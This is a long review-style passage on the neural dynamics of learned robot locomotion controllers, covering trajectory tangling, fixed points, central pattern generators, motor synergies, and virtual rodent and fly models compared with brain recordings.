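Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, studied a simulated ANYmal whose controller had an LSTM layer with 128 memory cells and produced 12 joint torques. At 2 m/s, the cells traced a smooth, nearly circular loop, while the torques traced a figure-eight with sharp bends. To compare the two, they used trajectory tangling, a measure from a 2018 study of monkeys by Russo and colleagues:

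$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot x_t - \dot x_{t'} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - x_{t'} \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\dot x_t$ is its velocity, and $\varepsilon$, a tenth of the variance of $x$, prevents division by zero. Tangling is high when the state is in nearly the same place at two different times but moves in different directions.

The figure-eight $(\cos t,\ \sin 2t)$ passes through its centre twice per cycle in different directions. A third coordinate, $\beta \sin t$, separates the two passes by $2\beta$. For these two moments, the ratio in the formula is 40 when $\beta = 0$ and 0.96 when $\beta = 1$. The first two coordinates still trace the same figure-eight, so a network can produce tangled commands from a much less tangled internal state.

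Low tangling makes a rhythm easier to protect from noise. Suppose that the input is constant and the velocity depends only on the state, $\dot x = f(x)$, with $f$ changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

$$\lVert \dot x_t - \dot x_{t'} \rVert \le L\,\lVert x_t - x_{t'} \rVert, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q(t) \le L^2$$

A tangling of 40 therefore requires an $L$ of at least 6.3. Where $f$ changes this steeply, a little noise can push the state onto the wrong trajectory. Low tangling makes such steep changes unnecessary, but it doesn't guarantee stability. The limit doesn't apply to a layer whose input changes, because the same state can then lead in different directions.

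Rush and colleagues simulated 100 robots for ten seconds in each of several conditions, including walking forwards, backwards and sideways and turning while walking. Activity in the memory cells was less tangled than the torques, just as activity in the monkeys' motor cortex was less tangled than that in their muscles. The loops in motor cortex rotated in the same direction whether the monkeys pedalled forwards or backwards, but the robot's loops reversed when it walked backwards. The robot's loops still stayed untangled because the reversed loops occupied a different part of the space.

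Some of the difference in tangling between cells and torques probably comes from the architecture. The cells have 128 dimensions and the torques have 12, so the cells' trajectory is less likely to pass close to itself. An LSTM cell also tends to change smoothly because each update can carry over much of its previous value. Measuring tangling in an untrained LSTM given the same sensor readings would show how much training adds. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* points out that low tangling is desirable for the whole dynamical system rather than for each part, and that a sudden change of input should increase it. A good controller therefore doesn't need low tangling in every part, and in a walking robot the whole system also includes the legs.

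The study also looked for a direction in the memory that tracks walking speed. Rush and colleagues averaged the cell activity over a stride at seven speeds from 0.8 to 2.0 m/s. The first two principal components, the directions in which activity varies most, contain most of the loop itself, so they searched the next ten. They collected the averages in a matrix $X$ with seven rows and ten columns and solved

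$$\max_{\lVert d \rVert = 1} \lVert X d \rVert$$

The loops for different speeds were stacked along the resulting direction $d$. This is unsurprising, because the controller receives the speed command as an input and $d$ was chosen to spread the averages. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), forward speed also forms a gradient in the memory of a network that predicts robots' movements but doesn't control them. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the controller's memory while keeping the command fixed would test whether this direction sets the speed.

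The loops have to change with speed because the robot speeds up mostly by lengthening its stride, so running the same loop faster would not be enough. Between 0.8 and 2.0 m/s, the stride frequency rose only from about 1.8 to 2.3 Hz, while the distance covered per stride roughly doubled, from 0.44 to 0.87 metres.

### Robust and fragile controllers

A second study, *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023), compared two LSTM controllers of the same size that differed in how well they withstood pushes. Training propagated errors back through 16 time steps for one controller and only 4 for the other. Both windows are shorter than a full stride at the frequencies above. During training, both simulated robots received random pushes of up to 0.23 times their body weight along each axis. After training, the researchers pushed the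 walking robots sideways for 100 or 200 milliseconds with forces of up to four times body weight.

| | 16-step training | 4-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Training window | 320 ms | 80 ms |
| Range of pushes reliably survived, in body weights | −3.5 to 3 | −2.5 to 1.5 |
| Stable fixed points | 2 | 2 |
| Marginally stable fixed points | 0 | 1 |
| Saddles | 1 | 4 |
| Response to a command to stand, with no sensory input | stands still | steps in place |

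Rush and colleagues attribute the stepping to the larger number of fixed points with unstable directions, which keep the hidden state moving when it should settle. This is plausible, but they searched for fixed points with the sensory input set to zero, and a standing robot's joint readings need not be zero. The sine-wave network shows that fixed points can change with the input. Repeating the search with readings from a standing robot would test the explanation more directly.

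The comparison also needs more than one controller of each kind, because the number of fixed points could vary between training runs. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* reports that the geometry of activity can differ greatly between architectures, while the arrangement of fixed points and limit cycles is often the same. Fixed points are therefore a promising basis for comparing controllers, but linking extra saddles to fragility would require a similar population of walking controllers.

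Rush and colleagues then displaced the hidden state of the 16-step controller during walking. Displacements along the dominant principal components had larger effects than others and changed activity in other directions. The state returned to its loop in less than half a stride. A displacement along the loop's direction of travel left the gait shifted in time. The same displacement had almost no effect when applied at a moment when it was at right angles to that direction.

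They interpret this as evidence for structured, low-dimensional dynamics like those in primates. But timing should matter in any stable limit cycle, including the simple oscillator above, because errors in amplitude disappear while errors in phase remain. The result is better evidence of the network's role in producing the rhythm. The researchers moved only the hidden state, not the legs. If the network simply followed the legs, sensor readings from the legs should have pulled it back to its original timing. The network did not return to that timing, so its altered commands must have shifted the legs as well.

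According to the study's abstract, the fragile robots also kept walking when their recurrent state was set to zero. Rush and colleagues conclude that these robots rely more on sensory input and less on memory. This conclusion would fit the robots' shorter training window. However, the paper gives no measurements for this result, and it is unclear whether the state was reset once or held at zero. The difference matters because a network might rebuild its state from a few sensor readings after a single reset, but would have no memory if the state were held at zero.

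### Where the rhythm comes from

A controller doesn't need memory to walk rhythmically. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) found repeating phases in HalfCheetah's movements under a policy that maps only the current state to an action. Such a policy can use the position and speed of the legs to produce the next part of the stride. In the study of robust and fragile robots, a network without recurrence also withstood pushes better than the 4-step LSTM.

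Even the robust LSTM did not sustain a rhythm in the test without sensory input. Its hidden state spiralled towards one of the two stable fixed points and stopped. The spiral shows that the hidden state has some tendency to rotate, but in this test it needed input from the moving body to keep rotating.

Networks with no rhythm of their own can also recover from a push, so recovery can't show whether a network generates its own rhythm. For example, a single memory unit that keeps 80% of its value at each step and adds its input shrinks any disturbance by 20% per step, like the robot on a line with a gain of 0.2. If its input repeats every 20 steps, its state does too. In the first of the two studies, one simulated ANYmal was pushed as it walked, and its memory returned to its usual loop within one or two strides. This confirms that the robot and network together have a stable cycle, but the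 single memory unit would also return to its loop after a disturbance.

Li and colleagues found larger networks of this kind in their mazes and video games. They ran each policy twice with a tiny difference between the starting states and measured the average growth of that difference:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}$$

Trained networks had negative values of $\lambda$, so the difference shrank, while random networks had positive values. Li and colleagues attribute the loops in memory to a contracting network responding to observations that repeat from episode to episode. They therefore define the limit cycle on the joint state of policy and environment. In walking, the feet's repeated contact with the ground could have a similar effect, though these experiments didn't include a walking robot.

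A central pattern generator is a network that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Vertebrates have such networks in the spinal cord. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, report that an LSTM developed a central pattern generator while learning to control the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 robot whose motors respond 76 milliseconds late. With such a delay, sensor readings are a poor basis for choosing the next command. The LSTM learned a stable gait directly, while a feedforward network needed the delay to be increased in stages during training. Memory alone was not enough, since a transformer and a GRU, another type of recurrent network, failed to learn within the training budget.

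Weddington and colleagues tested the networks on simulator observations, with the joint readings delayed by up to another 320 milliseconds. The LSTM's commands stayed at 5.3 Hz. At the longest delay, their amplitude was 0.49, against 0.16 for the feedforward network. However, a delayed rhythmic signal still has the same rhythm, so the readings could have continued to drive the LSTM. Setting the joint readings to zero is a better test. The LSTM's gait then had a correlation of 0.83 with its normal gait, compared with 0.70 for the feedforward network. But both networks still received their own previous commands, which gives even a feedforward network a form of memory.

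On the real robot, another network predicted the joint positions from the LSTM's commands, and these predictions replaced the actual readings. Only 6 of the 60 inputs came from sensors, which measured the body's rotation and tilt. The robot walked, so the LSTM did not need feedback from the real joints, but it still received simulated feedback through the predictions.

The gait frequencies are further evidence that leg mechanics didn't set the rhythm. In simulation, the policy ran 50 times a second and the gait frequency was 5.3 Hz, or 9.4 updates per cycle. On the robot, it ran 25 times a second and the gait frequency was 2.8 Hz, or 8.9 updates per cycle. The rhythm slowed when the policy ran more slowly, whereas legs swinging at their natural frequency would have taken nearly the same time per cycle. This suggests that the policy and its simulated feedback produced the rhythm.

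Holding every input constant, including the previous commands, would test whether the LSTM can oscillate on its own. If the hidden state kept circling, the network would be a central pattern generator in the strict sense. A search for fixed points under the same constant input should then find one with an unstable pair of eigenvalues that rotates the state by about 40 degrees per update.

### Built-in oscillators and changes of gait

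In controllers with built-in oscillators, the source of the rhythm is known from the design. Engineers usually give each leg one oscillator and connect their phases:

$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j r_j\,w_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i - \phi_{ij})$$

The term $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between legs $i$ and $j$, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the phase difference towards which it pulls them. In a trot, diagonal legs have a phase difference of zero and the two diagonal pairs are half a cycle apart. In *AllGaits* (2024), a learned policy adjusts the oscillators 100 times a second, while the oscillators update 1,000 times a second. Their phases and amplitudes can be read directly rather than inferred from the activity of 128 memory cells.

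Legs can coordinate through the body even when the oscillators driving them are not connected. *Online Optimization of Central Pattern Generators for Quadruped Locomotion* notes that such oscillators can produce different gaits if each responds to the force on its own leg, because the legs share the robot's weight and so affect one another. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes even open-loop oscillators, which receive no feedback, as potentially effective baselines. A learned policy that walks well with built-in oscillators may therefore contribute little to the basic rhythm, so experiments should compare it with the oscillators alone.

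*DeepTransition* (2023) used a learned controller with a central pattern generator to study why four-legged animals change gait as they speed up. It proposes that the main reason is to avoid falls, rather than to save energy, which is the usual explanation. On flat ground, the robot's change from a walk to a trot both saved energy and made falls less likely. When the robot had to cross a series of gaps, it changed from a trot to a pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground together. Avoiding falls was the only measured benefit present in both cases. But reinforcement learning for walking commonly penalizes falls, and a policy trained that way would be expected to choose gaits that avoid them. The result is therefore stronger evidence about learned controllers than about animals.

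## How few command patterns a learned controller uses

The ANYmal robot has 12 motors, and a simulated pair of human legs can have 80 muscles. A controller could in principle command each one separately, but in practice many of the commands rise and fall together. A few fixed patterns, each scaled up and down over time, reproduce most of a recording of these commands. Researchers call such a pattern a synergy. The idea comes from neuroscience, where it could explain how a nervous system controls hundreds of muscles with far fewer signals. A learned controller might use synergies to simplify its task, or the body and the task might make the commands look simple regardless of what the network computes.

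### Extracting the patterns

Write the recorded commands as a matrix $X$ with a row for each joint or muscle and a column for each time step. After subtracting each row's average, $\bar X$, factorization approximates the rest by a product of two smaller matrices:

$$X \approx \bar X + WC, \qquad \text{VAF} = 1 - \frac{\lVert X - \bar X - WC \rVert^2}{\lVert X - \bar X \rVert^2}$$

Each column of $W$ is a synergy, and the matching row of $C$ is its time course. Reconstruction quality is measured by variance accounted for (VAF), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $W$ and $C$ with the highest VAF for a given number of patterns. Non-negative matrix factorization does not subtract the mean, and it allows no negative entries, which suits muscles because they can only pull.

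Suppose a hip, a knee and an ankle receive the commands $s(t)\cdot(2,\ 1,\ -2)$, where $s$ is a sine wave with variance 1, and each joint also receives independent noise with variance 0.5. The commands have variances of 4.5, 1.5 and 4.5, or 10.5 in total. PCA recovers the pattern (2, 1, −2), along which the variance is 9.5. The other two directions contain only noise, each with variance 0.5. One pattern accounts for 90.5% of the variance and two for 95.2%. A researcher who requires 90% will therefore report the correct number of synergies, which is one, but requiring 95% would give two.

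### Synergies that develop during training

Chai and Hayashibe (2020), in *Motor Synergy Development in High-Performing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, looked for synergies in controllers whose training did not reward them. They trained three simulated runners for 3 million steps each: HalfCheetah, which moves in two dimensions, a heavier version of it, and a three-dimensional one. The reward took account only of performance and energy. To avoid choosing a threshold, they averaged the VAF over every possible number of patterns $n$, up to the number of joints $N$. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, give the formula for this "synergy level":

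$$\zeta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{VAF}_n$$

For the three joints above, $\zeta$ is 0.952. The minimum possible value is $(N+1)/2N$, which is 0.67 for three joints, so a high value is less impressive than it would be on a scale starting at 0.

The synergy level of the joint torques rose as the runners improved, and the joints within each leg came to move in phase. The learning algorithm SAC produced better runners and higher synergy levels than another algorithm, TD3. According to Tohoku University's *深層強化学習による運動学習過程におけるシナジー発現プロセスの存在を実証* (2020), the synergy level was more closely related to speed per unit of energy than to speed or energy alone.

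Chai and Hayashibe take this as a sign that robots with many joints need synergy to move efficiently. A simpler explanation is that training removes jitter, which uses energy without moving the robot forward. In the three-joint example, reducing the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.125 raises the synergy level from 0.952 to 0.987 without changing the pattern.

Tanaka and colleagues used the measure to score unlabelled demonstrations of mixed quality. A robot that does nothing can have a high synergy level, so they added a term that favours variation. Across nine simulated locomotion datasets, the rewards derived from this score correlated with the true rewards at 0.53 to 0.996, although they had tuned the weight of the added term to make this correlation high. They also warn that a repeated failure can be well coordinated, while a successful recovery can involve many dimensions. Using few patterns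 is therefore not a reliable sign of skill.

### Reusing patterns to learn harder tasks

If synergies capture something useful about movement, a controller that starts with them should learn faster. In *SAR*, Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023) tested this on simulated legs with 80 muscles. They first trained a policy for 1.5 million steps to walk on flat ground, which was too short for it to learn to walk. They recorded its muscle activations and extracted 20 patterns that covered more than 80% of the variance. A new policy then learned to set the strengths of these 20 patterns instead of controlling the 80 muscles separately. The comparison policy controlled the muscles directly and had the same total amount of training.

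| Test | Average distance with 20 patterns | Average distance with separate muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 11.7 m | 0.8 m |
| Uneven ground, no further training | 2.3 m | 0.8 m |
| Hills, stairs, uneven ground and diagonal walking, new policies trained with the same patterns | about 8 m | about 0.5 m |

In a second experiment, a hand with 39 muscles learned to turn objects to a requested orientation. The patterns came from practice with eight objects. Because fine manipulation may need movements outside those patterns, the policy produced both a synergy command and a separate command for each muscle, which were blended in a fixed proportion $\varphi$:

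$$a = \varphi\,a^{\text{syn}} + (1-\varphi)\,a^{\text{sep}}$$

With 100 objects, this policy succeeded more than 70% of the time. A policy that simply continued training after the practice with eight objects stayed below 20%, so the extra training doesn't explain the difference.

The patterns help with learning, but those in the leg experiment came from a policy that couldn't walk, so it's hard to call them components of a walking skill. They may mostly reflect which muscles pull on the same joints. Giving another policy 20 random patterns would show how much of the benefit comes from having fewer commands to learn.

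*DynSyn* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) derives synergies from the dynamics of the body, without a trained controller. It applies random perturbations to a simulated body to find muscles that work together, and a policy then adapts these groups to the task and the current state. The method learned from fewer samples than the baselines.

Restricting a controller to command patterns can also make its muscle activity more human-like. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) compared two walking controllers trained with reinforcement learning, one restricted to muscle synergies and one that controlled each muscle independently. At 1.2 m/s on level ground, only the restricted controller kept the activity of all eight leg muscles examined within the range of human recordings.

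Fewer commands don't guarantee success, however. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that included table tennis with a simulated arm and trunk controlled by 275 commands. A standard reinforcement-learning method that grouped muscles to reduce the number of commands returned no balls in 100 trials after 10 million training steps. Adding a curriculum, which makes the task harder in stages, raised its success rate only to 2%.

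### What the task and body explain

Steady walking produces low-dimensional commands almost automatically. Suppose the command to joint $i$ repeats with every stride and contains only the first $H$ multiples of the stride frequency $\omega$:

$$u_i(t) = \bar u_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(p_{ih}\cos h\omega t + q_{ih}\sin h\omega t\big)$$

Every joint's command is then a mixture of the same $2H$ waves, so $2H$ patterns reproduce all the commands perfectly. With $H = 2$, four patterns are enough for 12 motors or 80 muscles, whatever network produced the commands.

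*Arnold* (An, Chiappa and colleagues, 2025) reports four patterns that accounted for 94.7% of the variance in 14 leg muscles of a simulated walker. The patterns grouped muscles in recognizable ways. For instance, one combined the calf muscles that push the foot off the ground. A smooth rhythm could explain why there are only about four patterns, but not which muscles belong to each.

The body also limits movement. One finger muscle can bend several joints, and a standing leg can't move freely without affecting the rest of the body. *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) argues that low-dimensional recordings are unsurprising, because any controller has to choose from the limited set of actions that the body and task allow.

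Training can add correlations too. *Evolving the Complete Muscle* (2026) describes Lattice, an exploration method that adds noise to a policy's internal state so that several muscles vary together. An and colleagues used Lattice to train some of the expert policies that Arnold later imitated, so some of Arnold's coordination may come from that noise.

A policy doesn't need hidden layers to produce synergies. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained policies of the form $a = Ks$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix and $s$ is the robot's state. They found $K$ by trying random changes and recording which directions improved the reward. These policies matched the best sample efficiency reported on the standard simulated locomotion tasks, and training them took at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing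 methods. If a running robot's states vary in only four dimensions, $Ks$ can't vary in more than four, so the commands will have few patterns even though the policy contains no separate modules for them.

The simulations may also help explain why linear policies succeed. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, suspects that the benchmarks test the ability to exploit the simulator's approximations more than the ability to walk sensibly. Either way, the success of linear policies shows only that these tasks don't require complex internal organization, and a larger network may still have it.

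### Surrogate data and untrained networks

A researcher can measure how much coordination adds by comparing the recording with surrogate data, which are artificial recordings that keep some of its simpler properties. For a periodic gait, the researcher can shift each joint's commands by a random fraction of a stride. This keeps every joint's rhythm and range but breaks the timing between joints. In the three-joint example, shifting only the ankle by a quarter of a stride lowers the first pattern's share from 90.5% to 52.4%. Two patterns still account for 95.2%, because the shared rhythm alone guarantees that two are nearly enough. One pattern is nearly enough in the original recording because the joints are coordinated.

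Ordinary shuffling is less suitable. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that shuffling time points preserves the dimensionality of the data but not its smoothness, and shuffling task conditions does the reverse. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham introduced a method that preserves both. According to *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, it generates surrogate datasets with the same averages and the same correlations across time, neurons and conditions as the original. A finding goes beyond these simple properties only if it is stronger in the original than in the surrogates.

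For a robot, joints or muscles take the place of neurons. However, PCA depends only on the correlations and variances across joints, so surrogates that preserve these will on average have the same synergies and VAF as the recording, and can't show that the number of patterns is surprising. They are useful for claims about how the patterns change over time, such as whether activity rotates in a consistent direction. Even then, a robot may have too few joints for a clear result. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations that were significant in a large population of neurons were no longer significant in a sample with only as many neurons as there were muscle or joint signals.

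An untrained network is another useful baseline, but the comparison is unfair if it controls the robot, which will fall over instead of walking rhythmically. It is better to record the sensor readings of a trained walker and feed them to both networks. If the untrained network's commands have just as few patterns as the trained network's, the low dimensionality probably comes from the readings. If the trained network's commands have fewer, training has added some coordination.

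### Small components that matter

None of these comparisons shows which patterns the robot needs. To test this, Chiappa and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring musculoskeletal skills with curriculum-based reinforcement learning*, removed parts of the control signal while a policy was running. The method keeps the first $N$ patterns, the columns of $V_N$, and deletes everything else from each command:

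$$a'_t = \bar a + V_N V_N^\top (a_t - \bar a)$$

More dimensions contributed to performance than a conventional synergy analysis suggested. An and colleagues repeated the test with Arnold, a transformer that controls several simulated body parts, on 11 tasks for a hand with 39 muscles. They ran 100 episodes per task for different values of $N$. A few patterns were enough for simple reaching when they were extracted from that task alone, but many more were needed when they were extracted from all tasks together. VAF again underestimated how many patterns the policy needed.

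The patterns also differed much more between tasks than between policies. This fits the view that the task determines the patterns, but the policies were not independent, because Arnold had learned by imitating the experts it was compared with.

Performance may also drop after a deletion because the altered commands take the hand into states the policy has never encountered. An and colleagues therefore retrained smaller policies within the restricted set of commands. Retraining by imitation mostly made little difference, so unfamiliar states were probably not the main problem. Reinforcement learning recovered performance with fewer patterns on some of the easier tasks but worsened it on the hardest ones. The deletion test gives an upper limit on how many patterns a task requires, since a policy trained differently might need fewer.

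An and colleagues conclude that patterns which add little to the VAF can still be essential for control. They cite Yan and colleagues, who found that low-variance components of hand movement can be relevant to the task.

Balance shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot's sideways lean $x$, in degrees, grows by 10% per step unless the policy corrects it, and small disturbances $\eta_t$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees arrive at every step:

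$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + c_t + \eta_t, \qquad c_t = -0.3\,x_t$$

The correction $c_t$ keeps the lean small, so the correction itself stays small, with a variance of only 0.0025. If the main walking pattern has a variance of 9, as in the three-joint example, the correction accounts for less than 0.03% of the total, and any usual threshold would discard it. Without the correction, a lean of 0.1 degrees grows to almost 12 degrees in 50 steps. A push that tilts the robot by 3 degrees leaves a lean of about 0.3 degrees after ten steps with the correction, and 7.8 degrees without it.

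Recording the robot while someone pushes it helps little, because even with a 3-degree push every 50 steps, the correction would account for only about 0.5% of the variance. To find directions that account for so little variance, a researcher has to delete or perturb them one at a time and then push the robot.

Measures based on variance can also distort what researchers find inside a brain or a network. *Decoding hand kinematics from population responses in sensorimotor cortex during grasping* (2019) used neural activity to predict components of hand movement, and $R^2$ dropped sharply for the smaller components. The drop disappeared with an error measure that depends less on the size of the signal. The neurons carried information about small adjustments of the hand as well as large ones. A walking policy may similarly devote part of its computation to corrections that hardly appear in its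 commands.

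## Virtual animals compared with recorded brains

A virtual animal is a simulated body with a real animal's proportions and joints, controlled by a trained network. Neuroscientists use it to test whether the network's activity resembles that of a real brain during the same behaviour. Rush and colleagues used tangling to compare walking robots with monkeys, but that comparison was looser because the robots and monkeys had different bodies and moved differently. A virtual rat can have nearly the same body as a rat with electrodes in its brain, and it can copy that rat's movements. Researchers can also observe and edit every unit of its network, which nobody can do in a brain.

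### The virtual rodent

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built a virtual rat body in the physics simulator MuJoCo, based on measurements of laboratory rats. The body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The neural network that controls it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image from a camera on the head, touch signals from the paws, and readings of posture and acceleration.

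One network learned four tasks through reinforcement learning: jumping over gaps in a corridor, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network received no task label, so it had to recognize each task from the image.

The network has two main parts. The core is an LSTM that learns to predict future reward. The policy has one to three more LSTM layers, which receive the core's output and produce the commands. Errors in the commands never change the core during training.

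To find out what each layer represented, Merel and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They sorted the rodent's behaviour into 50 clusters, averaged a layer's activity within each, and computed the similarity of every pair of averages. They then did the same with descriptions of the behaviour itself, such as joint speeds, and compared the two tables of similarities. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of centred averages, with one row per cluster, the score is the centred kernel alignment:

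$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The score is 1 when both sets have the same pattern of similarities, even if no single units match. Suppose two network units respond to walking with (1, 0) and to rearing with (0, 1), while two neurons respond to the same behaviours with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), respectively. Neither neuron responds like either unit, but in both systems each behaviour has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the score is 1.

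Core activity typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds and corresponded better to slow features of behaviour than to fast ones, whereas policy activity changed within a second and corresponded better to fast movements. The policy represented a behaviour such as running similarly across tasks, while the core's activity was distinct in each. Even the policy layer nearest the motors did not strongly encode the forces it was producing.

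Much of the difference between the core and the policy comes from training, which taught the core to predict reward and the policy to control movement. Merel and colleagues see this as an advantage because they can check whether neuroscience methods recover a division of labour they already know exists.

They also intervened while the rodent was moving. Holding 64 of the last policy layer's 128 units at their average activity disrupted the spinning jump that one version of the network used in the two-touch task. Silencing units in the core left the jump intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the ball. They also tried a form of activation injection, replacing a layer's state with the average activity recorded during a spin. This sometimes made the rodent spin. It worked more reliably in a layer near the output, where success is also less surprising.

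None of this work used recordings from a real brain. The virtual rodent's stride frequency while galloping matched that of rats, but its exact movements did not, and *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes them as unnatural. The model's activity therefore can't be compared moment by moment with that of real neurons, because a difference in activity could reflect a difference in movement.

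### Predicting neurons in moving rats

Imitation removes this obstacle. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues tracked freely moving rats in three dimensions, recorded their neural activity, and trained a network to make the virtual body repeat the rats' movements (*A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, *Nature*, June 2024).

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, rebuilt this system as an open tool, and their version shows how the imitation works. It starts from the tracked positions of 23 points on the rat. Because these points lie on the skin and the joints lie beneath it, a fitting procedure alternates between estimating the offsets and estimating the joint angles. A network then learns to move the body along the fitted path:

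$$z_t \sim q(z \mid s_t,\ s^{\text{ref}}_{t+1:t+K}), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\ z_t)$$

The encoder $q$ compares the body's current pose $s_t$ with the rat's next $K$ poses and compresses the result into a latent $z_t$, which Zhang and colleagues call the motor intention. The decoder $\pi$ combines $z_t$ with the body's sensor readings $x_t$ and outputs 38 torques. The reward favours a close match to the rat and penalizes energy use. On recordings left out of training, the median error was about 7 millimetres, less than 5% of an adult rat's body length.

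Such a network computes what *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) calls an inverse model, which turns a desired state into the motor commands that produce it. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and a command. Neuroscientists have long suspected that brains contain both, and the virtual rat gave them a way to look for an inverse model during natural behaviour.

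The comparison uses an encoding model, which in its simplest form is a linear probe that predicts the firing rate of a real neuron. Its inputs can be the activity of the network's units as the network copies the rat, or measurements of the movement, such as joint angles and speeds. Using the measurements corresponds to a representational model, in which neurons encode features of the movement. If the network's activity predicts firing rates better, the neurons carry information that a linear combination of those features does not capture.

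The recordings came from motor cortex and from the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting and learning actions. In August 2025 the team published an *Author Correction* (2025), because a bug had deleted short stretches of spikes and caused the quality filters to reject neurons that the electrodes had tracked well. After the repair, the samples were much larger:

| | Dorsolateral striatum | Motor cortex |
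|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the original paper | 1,249 | 843 |
| Neurons after the correction | 2,654 | 1,177 |
| Neurons predicted, original paper | 732 | 769 |
| Neurons predicted, after the correction | 1,788 | 1,095 |

The corrected counts of predicted neurons are 67% of the striatal sample and 93% of the cortical one. The conclusions stayed the same and the effects were similar in size, which is reassuring because the striatal sample had more than doubled. But these counts don't show how much of each neuron's activity the model explains. Neurons recorded together also share one rat's behaviour, so thousands of them are weaker evidence about rats in general than thousands of independent samples would be.

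According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, activity in the policy and value networks fitted the recordings better than the alternative representational models. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, describe the two regions as candidates for computing inverse dynamics. They are only candidates because the result shows what the neurons' activity resembles but doesn't yet establish its function.

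### Correcting only the errors that matter

The study also tested an idea about noise called the minimal intervention principle, which Almani and colleagues trace to Todorov and Jordan. The body has more joints than nearly any movement needs, so some errors cancel out. Todorov and Jordan showed that a controller designed to save energy should correct only the errors that affect the task.

Suppose a paw's height depends on the sum of two joint angles. The shoulder is 3 degrees too high and the elbow 1 degree too low, so the sum is off by 2 degrees. A controller that restores both joints makes corrections of −3 and +1. One that cares only about the paw can apply −1 to each, which leaves errors of +2 and −2 that cancel. In general, if $e$ holds the joint errors and $w$ their effects on the task, the smallest sufficient correction is

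$$u = -\frac{w^\top e}{w^\top w}\,w$$

If effort grows with the square of each correction, the full repair takes 10 units of effort and the minimal one takes 2. The full repair can also be less accurate. If each correction adds random error with a standard deviation of 10% of its size, the sum has an error of about 0.32 degrees after the full repair and 0.14 after the minimal one. Over many repetitions, minimal intervention produces a recognizable pattern in which the two joints vary in opposite directions from one attempt to the next and the paw's height hardly varies.

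Aldarondo and colleagues perturbed the latent variables of their network and, in Wang-Chen and Ramdya's summary, found evidence for this principle. The training makes such a result likely. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the latent is random, and a penalty keeps it close to a standard Gaussian distribution. The usual penalty for one component with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

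At $\mu = 0$, a component with $\sigma = 1$ has no penalty, while one with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a penalty of 1.8. Training should therefore make the network precise only where imprecision would spoil the imitation. The principle also describes a rat's brain only if variability in the rat's neurons follows the same pattern. Testing this requires recordings of repeated movements as well as perturbations of the network.

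### Simulated flies

The fruit fly suits this work because researchers have mapped its connectome, the complete wiring diagram of its brain. Virtual fly bodies are now very detailed. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) imaged a female fly under a microscope and built a virtual model of it with 67 body parts, 102 degrees of freedom and feet that can stick to a ceiling.

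One network learned to fly and another to walk by imitating real flies. The flight data were 216 trajectories totaling about 43 seconds, and the walking data totaled 64 minutes. On trajectories held out of training, the simulated flies resembled real ones in the timing of their steps and in how they rolled and pitched during fast turns, though they diverged slightly after the turn. The flight recordings came from a larger species than the one the simulated body was modeled on. The researchers adjusted the simulated air forces until the fly could hover, but flight remained stable when they varied those settings by 20%.

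All these comparisons concern movement. Vaxenburg and colleagues don't intend their networks as exact models of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. They also warn against giving the control signals a biological meaning and recommend interpreting only the resulting torques.

NeuroMechFly, a separate fly model, combines a hand-designed walking controller with a learned controller that steers it. Its second version, from 2024, added vision and smell. Wang-Chen, Ramdya and their colleagues connected it to a connectome-based model of the visual system to predict how particular neurons would respond while one simulated fly chased another. Neural recordings can test these predictions. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, efforts to align fly networks with recordings or anatomy are in their early stages.

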